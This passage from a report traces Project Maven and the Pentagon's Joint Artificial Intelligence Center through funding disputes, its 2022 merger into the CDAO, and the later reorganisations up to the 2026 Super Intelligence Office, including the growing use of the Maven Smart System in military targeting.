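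Schmidt's later investments raised the same problem. In 2019, a month after leaving Alphabet's board and while still advising the Pentagon, he invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that analyzed drone video. He said he had not urged the department to buy its software. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a December 2022 letter that his investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" of influence-peddling (Senator Warren's office, 2022). The published evidence on Maven also supports no more than such an appearance. Schmidt promoted a project his company was working on and had a financial interest in the outcome, but no record shows that he knew of the contract before the press did or helped Google win it.

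### What the JAIC took from Maven

In his statement to Congress, Schmidt urged the department to continue "down the pathway that Project Maven paved" and to build a foundation for similar projects. Patrick Shanahan's order then made Maven the JAIC's first National Mission Initiative, and around the beginning of 2019 Maven's director took over the JAIC.

In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lieutenant General Shanahan (2019) told the Senate that Maven had "directly informed" the JAIC's approach. Maven had produced a first set of data, tools and infrastructure, along with templates for contracts, testing and the assessment of software in use. The JAIC would also copy Maven's practice of forming teams from different parts of the department to carry out a series of short projects, aiming for the "early, demonstrable wins" that Shanahan thought it needed.

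In DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, Project Maven's future management remains unclear* (2022), Shanahan, by then retired, called Maven the "Big Bang" that he hoped would lead to an AI-enabled department. He had led the project, so he had reason to think well of it. But his account fits the June 2018 order, which called for getting existing AI into use, as Maven was already doing. The board had asked for a department-wide organization, but much of what that organization did more likely came from Maven than from the board.

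### Who controlled Maven

Military Times reported in June 2018 that the JAIC would take over Maven. The following March, Shanahan told the Senate that the JAIC's "Perception" initiative, which aimed to make surveillance analysis faster and more accurate, included Maven's efforts.

The budgets suggest that no such takeover happened. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* (2019) shows a request of $208.8 million for the center for fiscal year 2020. Congress gave Maven $221 million for the same year, according to Defense Daily, so Maven got more than the department had requested for the entire center that was supposed to run it. For 2021 the House wanted to cut Maven by $50 million, but the final defense authorization supported the full $250 million request.

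The JAIC did not take command of Project Maven either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* describes a plan to transfer ownership of the project from Washington Headquarters Services, an administrative agency, to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The Under Secretary's office had overseen Maven from the start, so Washington Headquarters Services had probably handled only its administration.

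In October 2021 the Department of Defense Inspector General (2022) still treated Maven's team as a separate body, under its original name, and told it to formalize its procedures. Maven did not change hands until 2022, when the intelligence under secretary gave it up.

The JAIC probably never took control of Maven or its funding, though it listed the project among its initiatives, used its tools and hired its director. Shanahan had told the Senate that the center would not control the execution or funding of the services' AI projects. Maven differed from those projects because the Deputy Secretary had assigned it to the JAIC by name, but it still stayed with the office that already had it.

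### From the JAIC's end to 2026

In April 2022, two months after the JAIC had become part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department set out to divide Maven between the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. According to Breaking Defense (2022), the agency's director, Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, said it would take responsibility for Maven's labeled data, algorithms, testing and platform. The agency already had a similar project and wanted both "together under one roof". This left the CDAO with the smaller share. In September, DefenseScoop found that the project's future management was still unsettled.

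The Maven Smart System, the software platform that most users now know as part of Maven, came about because Google left the project. Google was supposed to build Cukor's digital map, so he turned instead to Palantir, a data-analysis firm whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir did not want to build only a display and agreed after some persuasion. It developed a pilot over about six months, in competition with other companies. Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir, which he denies, and Manson told Hendrix that as far as she knew nobody had upheld the accusation.

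The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to find "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets, and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on one day, according to Kraus. The platform then spread to every branch of the US military, and NATO acquired a version in 2025. Manson reports that the platform draws on more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies. An official at the geospatial agency told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that large language models had then raised it to five thousand.

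In 2026 the military used Maven in its war against Iran and, reportedly, in capturing the president of Venezuela. US Central Command said it struck a thousand targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. It confirmed that it was using AI tools but did not name them. Manson identified the main one as the Maven Smart System, but cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that the pace of the strikes might not be due to AI.

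A commander still makes the final decision to strike. But Manson reported in 2023 and 2024 that the platform had replaced humans at three of the six points where they had taken part in the process before that decision, and left them only supervising at one other.

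## What the JAIC did and why it was merged in 2022

Project Maven stayed with the intelligence office, so the JAIC had to prove itself on other work. In late November 2018, the Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, told an audience from 380 companies and academic institutions that the center was open for business. Two weeks later, he told a House subcommittee that the center had nearly 30 people.

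### How the center worked

The JAIC staffed its National Mission Initiatives with its own people and with specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. A single service or agency organized and led each Component Mission Initiative, to which the JAIC could contribute money, software, computing and contacts with companies. In March 2019 Shanahan, the center's director, was discussing such help for projects in areas including suicide prevention, preventive medicine and war planning. He expected the number of these projects to grow quickly in fiscal year 2020.

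The JAIC began with two projects of its own, helicopter maintenance and disaster relief. For disaster relief, software would search video and still images for the edge of a wildfire. Deasy explained this choice in FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), saying that tools for scanning very large areas would be useful elsewhere in the department. The center was also preparing a project with US Cyber Command on mapping networks and finding compromised accounts, and was still defining another on operations against major powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) also lists projects on business processes and the health of troops.

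Every project was supposed to produce resources that later projects could use, such as labeled data, reusable code, testing standards or cloud services. The JAIC called these shared resources the Joint Common Foundation. Deasy said the center's success would depend on whether its tools gave the services a faster start than they would have alone, which was a sensible measure because the JAIC could not force anyone to use them.

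The JAIC did not control the services' own projects, but Shanahan wanted those above the $15 million threshold to start using common tools, manage their data well, test rigorously and share what they learned. He added that with more resources, the JAIC would take on a greater role in the services' programs.

First he needed to know what the programs were. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), he reported 511 projects whose main focus was AI in fiscal 2018, fewer than the 592 Griffin had cited. He said he wanted an account of them all, but "not to threaten somebody's budget". He said a $200,000 university research project might be exactly what the department needed, and he wanted to know whether anyone at the center of the department knew about it. Deasy doubted that all of the hundreds of projects were really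 AI. He told the House that some looked more like business analytics when examined.

### Helicopter maintenance

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part shortly before it fails, rather than after it breaks or on a fixed schedule. The software compares records of past failures with earlier sensor readings and mechanics' notes. It learns which patterns tend to precede a failure and looks for them in aircraft that are still flying. The people responsible for the aircraft then use its forecast to decide what to repair and when.

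The JAIC built on the work of the Defense Innovation Unit (formerly DIUx), which had looked for commercial products and tried them on Air Force and Army equipment. The two offices agreed that the unit would test what companies already sold and the JAIC would spread whatever worked. They were also arranging a production contract through the JAIC for one vendor that had passed such a trial, so that any military service could buy from that vendor.

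For its own first case, the JAIC chose the H-60 helicopters flown by the Army and its special operations units. Shanahan said that there was enough data to train the algorithms and that the project would use defined criteria to judge the return on investment. Mattis had also ordered the services to get more of their equipment ready for use. If the software worked, the JAIC would move on to other aircraft and to vehicles.

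Deasy expected data to be the main obstacle in all of the center's early projects. The JAIC would have to find out which source was authoritative, handle different formats and remove duplicates. For example, two databases might list different dates for when a mechanic last changed a helicopter part, and a model trained on the wrong database would learn incorrect patterns.

Michael Brown, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate that predictive maintenance could save the department billions of dollars, but this was a forecast. Shanahan's statement, written as the H-60 work was starting, gives no figures for breakdowns avoided or aircraft returned to service. The project is therefore better evidence of how the JAIC meant to operate than of whether the method worked.

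### Staff and money

In December 2018 the JAIC had 30 people, a mix of civilians and military personnel. Ten had come from the services, and Deasy planned to pair them with experienced data scientists and later send them back to their services to spread what they had learned. The JAIC still had 30 people in March 2019, though Shanahan expected more than 50 within five months. The staff were all on loan because the center would not get permanent posts until fiscal year 2020. Deasy thought the whole department needed several thousand people with AI skills.

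By February 2019 the JAIC had received less than $90 million. The request for fiscal 2020 was $208.8 million. DARPA was planning to spend $2 billion over five years on its AI Next research campaign, or about $400 million a year, nearly twice the JAIC's request. Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, told the House that the JAIC would handle near-term work, the Defense Innovation Unit medium-term work and DARPA the hard problems further out.

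Deasy described a hub near Washington with branches next to universities, which was closer to what Schmidt had wanted than the founding order was. He said the department was already choosing the sites. He mentioned the universities' skills but not a role for them in running the center.

### The board's AI principles

The Defense Innovation Board continued its work on AI after Recommendation 5. On July 11, 2018, two weeks after the founding order, Brendan McCord of DIUx presented the JAIC at the board's public meeting in California. According to C4ISRNET, he said the Defense Department was asking the board to help develop principles for the military use of AI by the end of that year. Google had just decided to leave Maven, and the Pentagon needed something to show wary engineers.

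The work took longer than planned. In February 2019 the Defense Innovation Board was still drafting, and Deasy and Shanahan told reporters that the JAIC would not wait for it to finish. Shanahan argued that the military already considered human judgment, lawful use and accountability in any new technology, and that neither the JAIC nor Maven was anywhere close to full autonomy. In July McQuade reported to the board on sessions with the department's leaders and at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

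The board approved its proposed principles for military AI in October 2019, and the department adopted a version of them in February 2020. Military AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This meant that people remain answerable for its use, developers try to avoid unintended bias, engineers can follow how a system works, testers check it for defined uses, and operators can switch it off if it misbehaves. The board's influence is much easier to establish here than in the design of the JAIC, because the department asked the board for a text and adopted it with modest changes.

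### Too little authority

In December 2018 the JAIC commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often works for the military, to examine how well prepared the Defense Department was for AI. RAND collected data from across the department and interviewed people inside and outside it. A year later RAND concluded that the department had given the JAIC a broad mandate without the visibility, authority or resources to carry it out.

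In March 2019, Senator Gary Peters asked Shanahan whether he had the authority he needed to buy technology. Shanahan said he did, but reserved the right to return in a year "and make a different case". In 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, advised that the center should report directly to the Secretary of Defense. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress placed the center under the Deputy Secretary instead and gave it its own power to award contracts, up to $75 million a year. The Pentagon's acquisition chief did not confer that power until August 31, 2021, eight months after the act became law.

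Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps succeeded Shanahan in the fall of 2020. He shifted the center from building its own products toward helping the rest of the department build theirs. This was closer to the standard Deasy had set, and it suited an office that would never have the staff to run many large projects. It also made the JAIC even more dependent on the services' cooperation.

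More than three and a half years after its founding, the JAIC still had no complete list of the AI projects it was responsible for coordinating. Congress had required the center to list the department's projects, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the list as the JAIC was being merged. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the list left out classified projects and any paid for from operations and maintenance accounts. JAIC officials expected to find more projects but could not estimate how many. Outside the services, the combatant commands and other organizations had about 125 projects, but only eight of them drew on procurement money, which pays for finished equipment.

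For a second audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO reviewed laws and strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed the whole department. None of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources needed or the risks. Officials were still writing guidance on who was responsible for what. GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them.

### The merger

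Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the merger on December 8, 2021. In her memorandum, attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she wrote that many parts of the department had made progress with data, AI and digital services, but that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed". A new official, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, would report directly to her. The office, also known as the CDAO, was to begin work on February 1, 2022, and be fully operational by June 1.

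| Office | What Hicks decided |
|---|---|
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | The CDAO became its successor and took over its staff, resources and authority |
| Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists | Kept its identity, but with the CDAO between it and the department's leaders |
| Chief Data Officer | Supporting staff moved to the CDAO; the officer still reported through the Chief Information Officer, as the law required |
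| Office of Advancing Analytics, part of the comptroller's office | Moved to the CDAO as far as the law allowed, with its data platform, Advana |

Hicks criticized none of these offices, and her stated reason is too general to explain why the JAIC could not continue under its new reporting line. Her earlier decisions suggest a more specific reason. In June 2021, she sent teams of data specialists to the combatant commands, with AI experts to follow by the end of the year, according to the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021). AI tools were of little use to commanders if nobody could find or combine their data, yet the department had separate offices for AI, data and its main analytics platform. John Sherman, the CDAO's first acting head, said the merger would give the department "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting data to advanced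 analytics, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

The merger is therefore weak evidence that the JAIC had failed. Hicks gave the CDAO all of the JAIC's contracting power, access to all of the department's data, and the right to request waivers from department rules, with deadlines for a reply. The CDAO therefore had more useful powers than the JAIC had started with. However, Sherman, who led the CDAO for the time being, was also the Chief Information Officer, the position to which the JAIC had first reported.

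Hicks tried to settle who was responsible for what in a separate Department of Defense memorandum, *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The research under secretary would lead AI policy from basic research to developmental prototypes, and the CDAO would lead from operational prototypes to use in the field. The Chief Information Officer kept responsibility for networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Porter had described much the same boundary between research and use in 2018.

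### From the CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary for three and a half years. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post from which Griffin had expected to run the AI center in 2018. Feinberg wanted tighter links between research, engineering and use. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Shanahan, by then retired, said that taking an office away from the Deputy Secretary signals to the force that it "isn't a priority", whatever the intent. A defense official told MeriTalk that the change would add no layers of review. The office had already lost many senior leaders and technical staff that year.

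Feinberg's decision reversed what the commission, Congress and Hicks had all wanted for the center. Shanahan's objection carries weight because he had worked below the Deputy Secretary's level as JAIC director. But Griffin's 2018 plan shows there had always been a case for keeping research and use under one official. The new structure may also make it easier to move ideas from DARPA into the field.

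In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and put the CDAO, DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and several other offices into one group under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. Breaking Defense reported that Shanahan liked the rationale but predicted friction, because the lines between the offices were blurring. Groen agreed and looked forward to the Pentagon writing code instead of org charts.

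Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy at the same time, built around seven urgent "Pace-Setting Projects". The CDAO's work to carry out his orders has included GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's military, civilian and contract employees access to generative AI tools. In June 2026, the CDAO (2026) cited Hegseth's January memorandums when it announced that it would move its search tool for department policies to the site. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's deputy head, was also working on data and computing infrastructure. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". The Defense Innovation Board had told the department the same thing in 2017.

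On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI. Its programs and contracts continue as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley heads the office, with Mapes as principal deputy. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that they are the only two officials still listed on the office's website, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running the Maven Smart System, its best-known program.

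### What remains of the JAIC's work

The JAIC's main task, getting existing AI into use, has survived and grown. The Super Intelligence Office has a larger role in the Maven Smart System than the JAIC ever had in Maven. It supports the system, and the department's leaders have ordered the office to turn it into a formal program of record, which usually brings more secure funding.

The shared tools have lasted only in other forms. By January 2023 the CDAO had merged key parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana, and in September 2025 it confirmed to GAO that it had stopped supporting the foundation and developed alternatives. The JAIC had evidently identified a real need, but the services did not come to rely on the platform it built.

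The work on responsible AI is in worse shape. In 2022 the department planned 64 efforts to put its principles into practice, with the CDAO in charge of the policy. In April 2026, 29 of them were still incomplete, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), an account of a GAO audit. In February 2026 the office's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts. A council set up to guide the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO this was because the division had other priorities.

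The office's authority over the services is still unsettled. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that the CDAO's responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the department because the documents defining them were late. The CDAO received its charter that month, but officials had to revise it because of the 2025 move. GAO made seven recommendations in 2022, and only the one calling for guidance on who is responsible for what is still open. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish that guidance by April 2027.
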